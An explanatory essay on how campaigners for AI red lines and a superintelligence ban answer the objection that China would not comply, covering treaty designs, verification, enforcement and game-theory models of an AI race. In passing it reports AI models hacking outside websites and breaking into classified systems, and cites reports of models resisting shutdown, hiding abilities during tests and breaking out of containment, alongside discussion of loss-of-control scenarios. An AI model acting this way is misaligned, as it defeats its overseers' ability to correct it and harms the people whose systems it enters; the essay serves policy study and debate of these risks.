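# How campaigners for AI red lines and treaties answer the objection that China would not comply

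## The campaigns for AI limits and the four claims inside the China objection

Since 2025, several non-profit groups have asked governments to prohibit the most dangerous kinds of artificial intelligence by international agreement, as earlier treaties prohibit biological and chemical weapons. These efforts include the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, ControlAI's lobbying, and a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The campaigners disagree about how much to forbid, but they agree that no country can deal with the danger alone, so they all face the objection that China would not comply.

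The objection focuses on China because China and the United States host most of the work on the most capable AI models. People who raise it make four different claims. Some think Beijing would never sign an agreement, while others expect it to sign and cheat. Others worry less about Beijing's conduct than about what Western countries would lose by holding back, and some doubt that anyone could punish a violation. Evidence that settles one of these claims can leave the others unresolved.

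### What there is to limit

Engineers grow a modern AI model from enormous amounts of data, as ControlAI's founder Andrea Miotti (2026) puts it in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, rather than writing it line by line like ordinary software. During training, specialised chips work through the data while an automatic process adjusts the model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A leading model needs thousands of expensive chips, in data centres that draw as much power as a small city. Campaigners think governments could police an agreement mainly because of this physical scale, since an inspector can look for a building full of chips much more easily than for an idea. However, better training methods let developers reach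 the same result with less compute each year.

Nobody can read a model's aims off its parameters or set them by hand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's draft treaty, describes this as a large part of the danger, because companies are building ever more capable systems without a reliable way to decide what those systems will pursue. The feared result is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked outside websites, according to the Center for American Progress report *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). These incidents fell short of full loss of control because people could still stop the systems. The companies paused training on their new models,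 strengthened their safeguards and then largely resumed.

Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, is AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The campaigns define it slightly differently. The Future of Life Institute's statement uses "essentially all" tasks, its press release uses "most", and MIRI uses "all". ControlAI defines superintelligence by its effect, as systems strong enough to outcompete humanity. These differences matter when drafting a treaty. A government cannot easily tell whether it is obeying a ban on something that nobody can measure before it exists, so MIRI's draft treaty forbids, among other things, training runs above a fixed amount of compute.

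Two more ideas come from arms control. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Reciprocity means that each side limits itself only as long as the other does. The two depend on each other because, as Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, restraint is rational for either country only if it has enough confidence that the other is constrained too. Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, thinks a pact could provide that confidence without any trust between the two governments.

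### What each campaign asks for

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which they launched in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people and more than 90 organisations have signed. They include 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), 11 former heads of state and ministers, and several well-known Chinese scientists and institutes. The signatories urge governments to "reach an international agreement on red lines for AI", with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that in late November the head of the UN was still asking for safeguards within another year.

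The campaign defines a red line as a specific AI use or behaviour that an agreement would forbid under all circumstances. As a limit on use, the organisers suggest that governments might forbid anyone to hand nuclear launch authority to an AI system. For behaviour, they suggest a ban on developing systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, or that nobody could immediately switch off once control had failed. The organisers endorse no particular list and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. This makes the Call easy to sign but hard to test against the objection, because there is not yet a text for China to accept or refuse.

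The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is much narrower in subject and much more drastic. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The institute, a non-profit that has worked on large-scale technological risks since 2014, launched the statement in October 2025. It announced more than 15,000 signatures on 22 October and later counted at least 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

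The signatories span an unusual political range. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. In an American poll the institute also published, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The poll is some evidence that an American government could find support at home for restraint. It is not evidence about China, and respondents might well have answered differently if they had been asked to assume that China would continue. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, describes the demand as milder than a ban in the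 usual sense. He says it would require adequate safety measures before a company builds something that might cause human extinction.

ControlAI works mainly by persuading legislators. The group, which describes itself as a non-profit working to avert extinction risks from superintelligence (ControlAI, 2026), has met hundreds of them, and Miotti counts more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada in a coalition that wants binding limits, up to a ban. In a Canadian campaign statement, ControlAI asks Ottawa to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligence. Ronald Reagan made that phrase famous in nuclear talks with the Soviet Union, and ControlAI puts much more weight on verification than on trust. Leahy and Alfour, writing for ControlAI in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, say that nobody can count on adversaries to obey "from the goodness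 of their heart". They want strict mutual monitoring, escalating consequences for violators, and duties that begin only "once a critical mass of actors have joined". They would prohibit superintelligence but only regulate and monitor what they call ASI precursors, such as chips, data centres and today's models, because these have so many other uses.

MIRI has made the most detailed proposal, a complete draft agreement in fifteen articles that its technical governance team published in November 2025. The first article, according to MIRI's *Summary*, bars signatories from developing or deploying superintelligence and from letting anyone in their jurisdiction work towards it. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its governing council. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what owners do with them, and signatories would restrict research that leads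 towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might have to last for decades.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their plan forgoes some useful AI, risks leaking secrets to inspectors and gives up America's technological lead. In mid-2025, they judged that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to such a plan. The version published in conference proceedings in July 2026, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, still says that the political will is missing. For governments that are not ready for the whole plan, they offer a staged route that starts with confidence-building and transparency measures.

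The two short public appeals, the Global Call and the Statement on Superintelligence, do not name any country in their demands. This probably helped them gather signatures, but it also means that anyone defending either text against the China objection has to find most of the answer elsewhere. ControlAI and MIRI, by contrast, have tried to include an answer in their demands.

### What critics mean when they say China would not comply

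Campaigners take the objection seriously. In *Panda vs. Eagle* (2024), Mark Brakel, then the Future of Life Institute's director of policy, argued for working with Beijing but granted that "pursuing cooperation on AI is foolish if China will race ahead regardless". The case for cooperation therefore depends on whether China will race ahead regardless, and critics interpret that condition in different ways.

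The simplest version of the objection is that China would not sign. On 8 September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress quotes the remark and notes that it can be read two ways. Chinese refusal may be what stops Washington, in which case Chinese agreement would remove the obstacle. Or China may just be the more convenient explanation, and Washington would decline even if China agreed.

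Others predict that China would refuse a deal on certain terms. The technology analyst Lian Jye Su said in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that Beijing will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and conclude that the United States should be ready to use threats to bring about a mutual deal. A person could accept both predictions and still think China would sign a treaty with different terms, which is roughly what Salib and Goldstein think.

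The most useful evidence is which limits Beijing proposes, which it rejects in talks, and whether it imposes burdensome rules on its own companies. Official speeches in favour of safety count for less because they aren't binding. China's refusal to discuss a pause on American terms would also be weak evidence of how it would respond to a treaty it had helped to write.

A signed agreement would not reassure everyone. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in September 2026 that an AI deal between Presidents Trump and Xi would be "like a one-page document". *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) quotes this and replies, "If only." A one-page document can record a promise, but it gives neither president a way to check whether the other is keeping it, and a government that expects no checks gives up little by signing.

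Scher and colleagues at MIRI state this suspicion plainly. They write that China "will assume the U.S. is hiding chips", that the Americans will assume the same of China, and that this could undermine the whole agreement. American critics seldom mention China's suspicion of the United States, but one sceptical reader considered cheating by both countries in a comment on a blog post about the superintelligence statement. The reader expected a prohibition to last until secret American military work, or possibly visible Chinese work, showed that development had continued.

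China's record under other treaties is some evidence of whether it would cheat, but most of the relevant evidence is technical. It includes how many chips a forbidden project needs, how likely satellites, electricity records, intelligence services or informers are to find them, and how the time to detection compares with the breakout time, which is how long a party that starts cheating needs to reach the forbidden result. A treaty can survive a good deal of bad faith if detection reliably comes first, but otherwise even a mostly honest partner is a worry. Scher and colleagues list secret state-backed projects inside member countries among the ways their own agreement might fail, and they concede that it is hard to predict how well their safeguards would work.

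Some critics care less about China's behaviour under a treaty than about the race itself. Bessent again, in the same week of September: if China "were to pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter", a remark from an event that *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) covers. This was a settled view and not a slip. Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, had the same message from the Treasury secretary in June. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essay Brakel was answering, put it in terms of political freedom: "The torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at human level across all cognitive work.)

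One claim in the objection is that Western restraint would hand China the lead. The claim is strong when one country stops alone, and campaigners partly accept it. Leahy and Alfour oppose a ban on new American data centres because it would be "unilateral disarmament". Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

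MIRI's plan for a mutual halt would end the American lead even if every party kept its promises, so even good verification would not satisfy a critic who values the lead for its own sake. Campaigners have to argue instead that the lead is worth little where it matters most. Brakel argues that a race makes sense only if somebody can win it, and nobody wins by being first to build a system that nobody can control. Analysts make a similar point in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, warning that the two countries risk driving humanity "off a cliff".

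Some of the evidence for or against this claim comes from measuring how large the American lead is, how fast it is shrinking, and how much of it depends on the activities that a treaty would forbid. The rest concerns whether developers will be able to control very capable systems, which has nothing to do with China. Someone who expects them to succeed has a reason to want the United States to build those systems first, and I doubt that facts about China would change their mind.

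The remaining issue is punishment, such as what would happen if inspectors caught a Chinese laboratory training a forbidden model and Beijing told them to leave. The policy writer Dean Ball raised a version of this problem when the superintelligence statement came out. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball's position implies that stopping superintelligence everywhere would take a "global organization with essentially unchecked power", which would be worse than the danger itself. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, denies that these are the only two options. Another respondent pointed out that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power in this way.

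Ball fears an enforcer that is too strong, whereas the more familiar worry is that nobody can coerce a nuclear-armed state with an economy the size of China's. Leahy and Alfour propose export controls, sanctions, tariffs and trade embargoes, and they also say that countries have a right of self-defence against a state that pursues superintelligence. If other methods fail, MIRI's draft allows narrow cyber and military operations against facilities that are developing it. The two powers that would lead MIRI's coalition would be both its main enforcers and the main suspects, and such threats are harder to believe against either of them than against a small country.

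Judging this claim requires cases where outside pressure changed a major power's behaviour, and an estimate of how long China would take to replace the foreign chips and machinery that other countries could withhold. It also matters whether those countries would accept the losses from withholding them. Ball's version needs a worked example of enforcement without a world authority.

### What the red-lines organisers reply

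None of the ten entries in the July 2026 version of the Global Call's FAQ deals with a major power that refuses to join or joins and cheats. Readers have to piece together a reply from the entries on feasibility and enforcement.

The organisers argue that international limits on AI are feasible because states negotiated the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War, despite mutual hostility. That is a fair answer to people who think rivals never sign treaties, but it does not address cheating. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and ran a large secret weapons programme in breach of it. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better example because it has an inspectorate, which has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. However, that total excludes any stockpiles that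 states have hidden.

The organisers answer the claim that China would refuse outright by citing the Mine Ban Treaty and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which coalitions of smaller states concluded without the largest military powers. How far these precedents help depends on the red line. Countries that forbid AI systems to pose as humans protect their own citizens whether or not China does the same. However, Scher and colleagues insist that a ban on superintelligence must cover all countries, because a single developer outside it could bring about the outcome it was meant to prevent.

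The entry on enforcement describes a treaty, national laws with severe penalties, and a technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. This is a sensible outline for disciplining companies, but it contains no penalty for a government that breaks the rules itself, and no entry addresses the fear of losing the lead. The organisers instead assume that even rival governments share an interest in avoiding disasters that would cross their borders.

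## The argument that Beijing's own interest favours limits

Other campaigners argue for the shared interest that the red-lines organisers assume. They start from the premise, which few critics would dispute, that China's leaders want to stay in charge of China. If superintelligence would take away that control no matter who built it, Beijing has a selfish reason to accept limits, even without goodwill towards the United States.

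### A race that the winner also loses

In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark (2024) called the contest between the United States and China a "suicide race". Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, was responding to a strategy that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls the "entente". Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries, and gain so much military superiority that those adversaries would give up competing.

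Tegmark expects an American sprint to AGI to provoke a Chinese one, and both countries to cut corners on safety as they compete. He argues that developers are closer to building AGI than to learning how to control it, so whoever builds it first will probably lose control of it. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this a suicide race, in which "both parties lose massively if either one crosses the finish line".

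The argument depends on the claim that control will come too late. Tegmark points out that companies mostly train models not to say bad things, which is different from training them not to want bad things, and that they spend much less on control than on capability. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for control. He adds that a company with a good plan would have no reason to hide it, because even the loser of the race would prefer its rival's system to be under control. But the lack of a published plan in 2024 doesn't prove that nobody will find one.

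Tegmark was writing about American security, and he proposed that each country adopt safety standards for its own sake. His reasoning also applies to Beijing, because a system that nobody controls endangers China as much as the United States. One reader of the essay thought the crux was whether loss of control is likelier and worse than permanent authoritarian rule, which many American supporters of racing fear most. Chinese leaders have a different fear to weigh against loss of control, which is that their government could collapse as the Soviet Union did in 1991. Amodei hopes that the entente might lead to an "eternal 1991".

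*Control Inversion* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, makes the longer case for Tegmark's premise. The institute's newsletter *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025) presents the study as a correction to the belief that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain unprecedented power and wealth. Aguirre thinks the builder would possess it only briefly, if at all. He counts a system as under meaningful human control only if people can understand it, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

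He gives three reasons to expect failure. Controlling a system means working against it, and the system would be faster and better at strategy than people are. Even a system that shared human aims would think too fast and in too much depth for anyone to supervise it. And companies under competitive pressure keep handing more decisions to AI and skimping on safeguards.

Aguirre explains the problem of speed by imagining a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the company's pace. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, more than two weeks pass at the office. In Jack Clark's summary of the analogy (*Import AI 435*, 2025), the staff mean well but can't wait that long for decisions, so they find ways around the boss until the company runs itself. Clark, who works at Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, found this "quite persuasive". The executive loses power without any rebellion,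 and a government such as Beijing's could lose power in the same way to an AI system that was entirely loyal to it.

Aguirre allows that controlled superintelligence might be technically possible. Developers would have to prove mathematically how their systems behave and expand the systems' abilities slowly, which would reverse almost all of their current priorities. His conclusion is therefore about the present course of development, and a government that believed it could take the slower route would have less reason to give up superintelligence altogether.

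### What a ruling party stands to lose

In June 2026, Miotti wrote that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, developing a technology that "could overpower the security forces of any government". He calls superintelligence the ultimate principal-agent problem, which is the problem of giving a task to someone whose aims may differ from your own. Armies and police forces rest on the assumption that people decide when to use force, and a superintelligent system would not need to respect those decisions.

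Miotti speaks of governments in general. The version about China adds that a ruling party that tolerates no rival centre of power would be unlikely to tolerate an AI system that became one. Beijing's treatment of ordinary chatbots gives this some support. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, says in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that Chinese regulators have checked more than 700 models before release, for their political messaging as well as their safety. Officials who worry about what a chatbot tells the public would probably worry much more about a system they could not switch off.

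That is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Censors check the output of products offered to citizens, but different officials would oversee a secret project under the army or a security ministry. After years of successfully controlling chatbots, officials could also become too confident that they can control later AI systems.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that the few people who controlled an obedient superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own state, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed. They had American democracy in mind, but China's leaders would also have to worry about which company, general or colleague controlled the system. However, the same advantage could tempt a leader who expected to control it personally. The party-control argument is therefore strong for a system that nobody can control, but much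 weaker for one that obeys its owner.

Miotti quotes the head of the US National Security Agency, General Joshua Rudd, as confirming that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A Chinese official could see that as a warning about what such systems might do to the Party's own networks, or as a reason to get one quickly.

### A worked example

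A small calculation with invented payoffs shows how far self-interest favours limits. Suppose that two evenly matched governments each choose either to race for superintelligence or to hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. A government that wins the race and keeps control of the superintelligence gets 100, and the loser gets −50. If either loses control, both get −1,000. Call the risk that a racing country loses control *p*, and assume for now that a second racer doesn't increase that risk.

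A government that races alone has an expected payoff of 100 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p*, or 100 − 1,100*p*. This is above 0 only if *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so a race that ends without loss of control is worth 25 on average. The table gives one government's expected payoff at a risk just below the 9% threshold and at a risk just above it.

| This government's choice | Risk 5%, rival holds back | Risk 5%, rival races | Risk 10%, rival holds back | Risk 10%, rival races |
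|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hold back | 0 | −97.5 | 0 | −145 |
| Race | 45 | −26.25 | −10 | −77.5 |

At 5%, each government does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both end up at −26.25 when they could have had 0 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is what people usually have in mind when they say that a race is inevitable. Below about 2.4% there is no dilemma, because both governments prefer a race to mutual restraint. At 10%, a government that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, so mutual restraint is stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

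However, if the rival races, racing is still the better reply, whether *p* is 10%, 50% or 90%. The rival has already exposed everyone to the danger, so the expected loss of 1,000 × *p* is the same under both options. The only remaining difference is that racing gives an even chance of winning, while holding back means certain defeat.

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, illustrates this argument with a story in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). Two tenants share a house that may be built of extremely flammable materials. Both like candles, but neither would light one if the other didn't, because a single candle could burn the house down. Once one tenant lights candles every night, the other may as well enjoy some too. Conitzer finds it crazy that the tenants would end up both lighting candles. He suggests they might have drifted into it by starting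 with tiny candles, much as AI developers got used to racing when their systems were weaker.

The result changes if a second racer adds to the danger. At a risk of 10%, a government that holds back while its rival races expects −145. If it joins in, it expects 25 − 1,025*q*, where *q* is the total risk with two racers. Holding back is better once *q* rises above about 16.6%. If each country ran an independent 10% risk, the total would be 19%, and restraint would be the best choice whatever the rival did. If the danger depended entirely on some fact about the technology that was the same for both, the total would stay at 10%. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two.

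Tegmark's claim that racing countries cut corners therefore bears on China's incentives, though he doesn't spell out how. If competition makes each project more dangerous than it would be alone, it could push the total above 16.6%, and China would then have a reason to hold back even after the United States had started. The example can't show whether competition is that harmful.

### Why a shared interest doesn't supply trust

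Wagman argues that each side needs confidence in the other's restraint, and the example also shows how much. With a risk of 10% and no added danger from a second racer, holding back makes sense only for a government that is at least 87% sure its rival will do the same. At a risk of 30%, the required confidence falls to about 19%, because the higher risk makes racing against a restrained rival much less attractive.

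Katzke and Futerman make the same point without numbers. The worse a race would be compared with mutual restraint, the less certain each side needs to be that the other is complying, so verification can be "far from perfect" and still be enough. They even suggest that two rational governments would hardly need enforcement, since neither would want to cheat. That seems too hopeful, because each government would have to know how the other rates the danger, and neither has much reason to trust what the other says about it.

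The more a government fears losing, the more it needs to trust its rival before holding back. This fear doesn't change the 9% threshold, because a government that faces a restrained rival isn't at risk of losing. If the harm from losing were set at 500 instead of 50, a government facing a risk of 10% would have to be about 96% sure of its rival's restraint before holding back. American officials who say that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead are in effect asking for near-certainty about Chinese compliance. Chinese officials who dread American dominance would presumably ask for the same about American compliance.

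Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the most serious case against the campaigners on this point. Tan, a finance researcher, models a race in which each side can deploy at any moment and the winner takes nearly everything. Since both sides suffer equally from a catastrophe, the harm does not affect their decision about when to deploy, as with the second racer in the example. Tan calls the result a "suicide region", in which governments deploy systems even though they expect to be worse off. Neither a larger catastrophe nor smaller disasters along the way would deter them, because the prize for coming first remains.

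An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies this to Washington and Beijing. Both may understand that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. Tegmark and Tan both think the race is suicidal, but they disagree about whether knowing this would stop anyone.

Much of that disagreement comes from their different starting points. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep accelerating, whereas a treaty is meant to change what the rival does. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the American policy institute RAND, look at an earlier stage, when two countries are still choosing whether to accelerate. They find that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived danger outweighs the advantage of being first, though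 the countries may still race. They think coordination has to rest on common knowledge of the danger, meaning that each government recognises it and knows that the other does too.

Companies in both countries are already competing hard, so Tan's starting point is uncomfortably close to the present situation. It is less clear whether the two governments are committed to reaching superintelligence. If Beijing is not, an agreement could still shape what each side expects of the other, and Tan's result is a reason to reach one quickly.

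### Whose estimate of the risk counts

All of these calculations use the deciding government's own estimate of the risk. Suppose campaigners and the White House put the risk at 20% while Beijing puts it at 5%. Given the payoffs above, China races whatever the United States does, even if the campaigners' estimate is correct. Washington knows this, so it races too unless it thinks a second racer adds much danger.

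Experts disagree about the size of the risk. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, report that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%. They also cite survey data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes, a category wider than extinction. A Chinese leadership could take either figure from respectable scientists, but in the example a government that used 5% would face a prisoner's dilemma, while one that used 10% would face a trust dilemma.

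Roussel and colleagues have built a fuller model of the choice between racing and pausing. Two of the seven co-authors, Aguirre and Risto Uuk, work at the Future of Life Institute, so the model comes partly from the campaign's side. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. The group uses it to work out how bad a loss of control must be, compared with the value of a safe win, before a government prefers to pause.

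For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas make a mutual pause stable once the harm from losing control is about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Above about 8.9 times, a country would pause even if its rival raced. These thresholds are probably too low for a real moratorium, because in the model a country that pauses can still win, and at no risk.

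The result for unequal countries gives less reason to hope that Beijing will restrain itself. Suppose the leading country has a 90% chance of winning if both choose the same policy. On the same formulas, it would pause even if its rival raced, once the cost of losing control roughly equalled the value of a safe win. The country behind would keep racing until that cost reached about 3.7 times the value of a safe win, because a cautious leader gives it a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this combination "Subversion". China is the country behind, so it would need to be considerably more worried about losing control than the United States before it chose to stop.

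They also argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, and that this recognition would move the world towards a stable moratorium. But their evidence is mostly open letters, American opinion polls and the safety institutes set up by Britain, the United States and their partners. That may show how Western governments see the danger, but it is poor evidence of the Chinese leadership's views.

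### Reasons Beijing might race anyway

Chinese leaders might believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. In the example, if they valued winning at 500 instead of 100, racing alone would be worthwhile at any risk below one in three. Katzke and Futerman reply that the assumptions behind such a race also make it dangerous. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments are well informed and want above all to survive. The advantage would be decisive only if the system's abilities grew too fast for any rival to catch up and the system undermined nuclear deterrence. Such rapid growth leaves the least time to develop and test controls. A system able to defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's if the owner lost control of it.

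A rival nuclear power that saw its deterrent was about to become worthless might attack the data centres before the project was finished. If its spies could steal the work, it might not need to attack, but then the leader would have no decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a racing state could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what was happening, could not see it, or thought they could win themselves.

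This is a good answer to someone who thinks that winning would be safe. It doesn't show that racing is always irrational, and Katzke and Futerman themselves give a counterexample. Suppose Washington believes that it would have a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it built it, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if Washington holds back. Suppose it also regards Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control. It will then build, because the risk from building is lower than the risk from holding back. China could reason in the same way about the United States. An agreement would change the choice only if it brought the chance of a rival project below 10%.

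In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, questions the value of winning by asking what the winner would do next. A country that reached AGI a year or two before China would set off a Chinese crash programme. It could then try to sabotage that programme, bomb it, buy China off, or enjoy faster growth until China caught up. Gwern doubts that people who favour racing have chosen any of these. The same question applies if China wins. If Beijing wouldn't be willing to attack American data centres during its brief lead, it should expect to gain much less from winning.

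Beijing may also doubt that superintelligence is worth racing for. Graylin thinks that only one or two Chinese laboratories share Silicon Valley's faith in AGI, and that the government cares more about getting good enough AI into most of its industry. This is one observer's opinion, but if it is right, Beijing would see less to gain from winning. If winning were worth 20 and the other payoffs stayed the same, racing alone would stop being worthwhile at a risk of only about 2%. But officials who don't believe in superintelligence are also unlikely to worry about losing control of it. They might readily sign a ban on it and then object to foreign inspectors in the data centres that their factories and hospitals use.

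Finally, Chinese leaders may accept that superintelligence is possible and dangerous but expect their engineers to control it. Aguirre's study is the campaigners' main reply, and Conitzer adds evidence that the subject is unsettled. At a meeting in October 2026, he joined a group assigned to list the conditions under which developers could reasonably let AI systems design their own successors. Some members wanted better cybersecurity first. Others wanted a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI with human interests, or some assurance that it wouldn't send out probes and take over most of the universe. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list.

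Many researchers hope that AI will do the remaining safety work itself. Conitzer calls relying on this a "Hail Mary", because people would still have to get the first automated safety researcher right without a clear idea of what they were guarding against. This is a strong reason for caution, but it does not show how large the risk is. A government whose own engineers put the danger at 5% could hear all of this and still decide to race.

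## How to weigh what Chinese leaders, scientists and companies say

Whether Beijing would accept limits depends on how dangerous its leaders think AI is. They publish no estimate of the danger, so campaigners rely heavily on public statements. The fullest collection is MIRI's memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), last updated in October. MIRI argues that China has signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017.

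MIRI chose the memo's quotations to show a desire to coordinate, so it left out the officials who ridiculed an American proposal to slow down and the companies that want models to train themselves. Anyone weighing the evidence fairly has to include these too, and then decide how much each statement should count.

### What MIRI collected

President Xi Jinping, the most senior speaker in the memo, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that governments must keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, speaking at Davos in January 2025, compared "reckless competition among countries" to a grey rhino, a large and obvious threat that people ignore. He offered to help write "robust rules" through the United Nations. In July 2023, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that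 people must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments".

The closest match to MIRI's worries comes from TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity and AI standards. In September 2026 it wrote that AI had shown a self-accelerating trend towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. It said the possibility of this outrunning human control "demands attention and vigilance". It also listed deception and disobedience among the risks of AI models, and described industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities during tests or broke out of containment.

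MIRI mostly quotes people fairly, but it has sometimes overstated what they said. In the July version of the memo, MIRI wrote that Xi had "warned that AI could escape human control", a paraphrase it had dropped by October. Both versions also join parts of two of Xi's sentences with an ellipsis. In the full speech, Xi follows the remark about AI's "staggering speed" with a general wish that AI develop for good. He mentions loss of control in the next sentence, which is about oversight. The ellipsis doesn't reverse Xi's meaning, but it links speed to loss of control more closely than he did.

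### Authority, specificity and cost

A reader can ask three things about any such statement: whether the speaker can commit the Chinese state, whether an outsider could tell if China broke the commitment, and what Beijing would have to give up to keep it. The same statement can be strong on only some of these. For example, when Xi agreed with President Biden in 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, the promise was authoritative and fairly specific. But Xi probably gave up little by making it, because a leader who guards power closely has little wish to let a machine decide whether to use those weapons.

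A statement's value as evidence depends mostly on what the speaker gives up by making it, because a government that has no intention of accepting limits can still make statements that require no sacrifice. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing would accept a binding limit on AI. A willing government would almost certainly declare that AI must stay under human control (say, a 95% probability), but an unwilling one probably would too (say, 90%). Hearing the declaration should therefore raise the reader's estimate only to about 31%.

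Suppose Beijing stopped a leading Chinese company from training a model because of the risk of losing control. If a willing government had a 40% chance of doing this and an unwilling one had a 10% chance, an observer who had put the probability that Beijing was willing at 30% should raise it to about 63%. These probabilities are invented, but they show why an observer can learn more from one act that requires a real sacrifice than from many speeches.

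The strength of the evidence also depends on how many of the statements are independent. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang asked for a governance framework with "broad consensus as soon as possible". A year later Xi asked for a "consensus-based" framework "at an early date", and an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal used almost the same words that November. This repetition suggests that the leadership has approved the phrase. It adds little evidence that Beijing would accept a particular limit, so counting each use separately overstates the evidence.

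### Xi's speech and the Party's journals

The full text of the Shanghai speech gives a more mixed picture than MIRI's extract. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, made four points. In the first, on growth, he urged countries to "seize this rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open-source AI and apply it across industry. In the second, on safety, he asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but in the same paragraph he opposed "overstretching the national security concept", which is how Chinese officials often describe American export controls. He compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". Xi wants AI to stay under control, but he gave no sign of wanting it to develop more slowly.

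Specialists found the speech significant but did not agree on why. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum run by Stanford's DigiChina project on Chinese technology policy, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called it Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically about AI. Chinese officials had long asked for "controllable" AI, but the word could refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. Arcesati thought it was still unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

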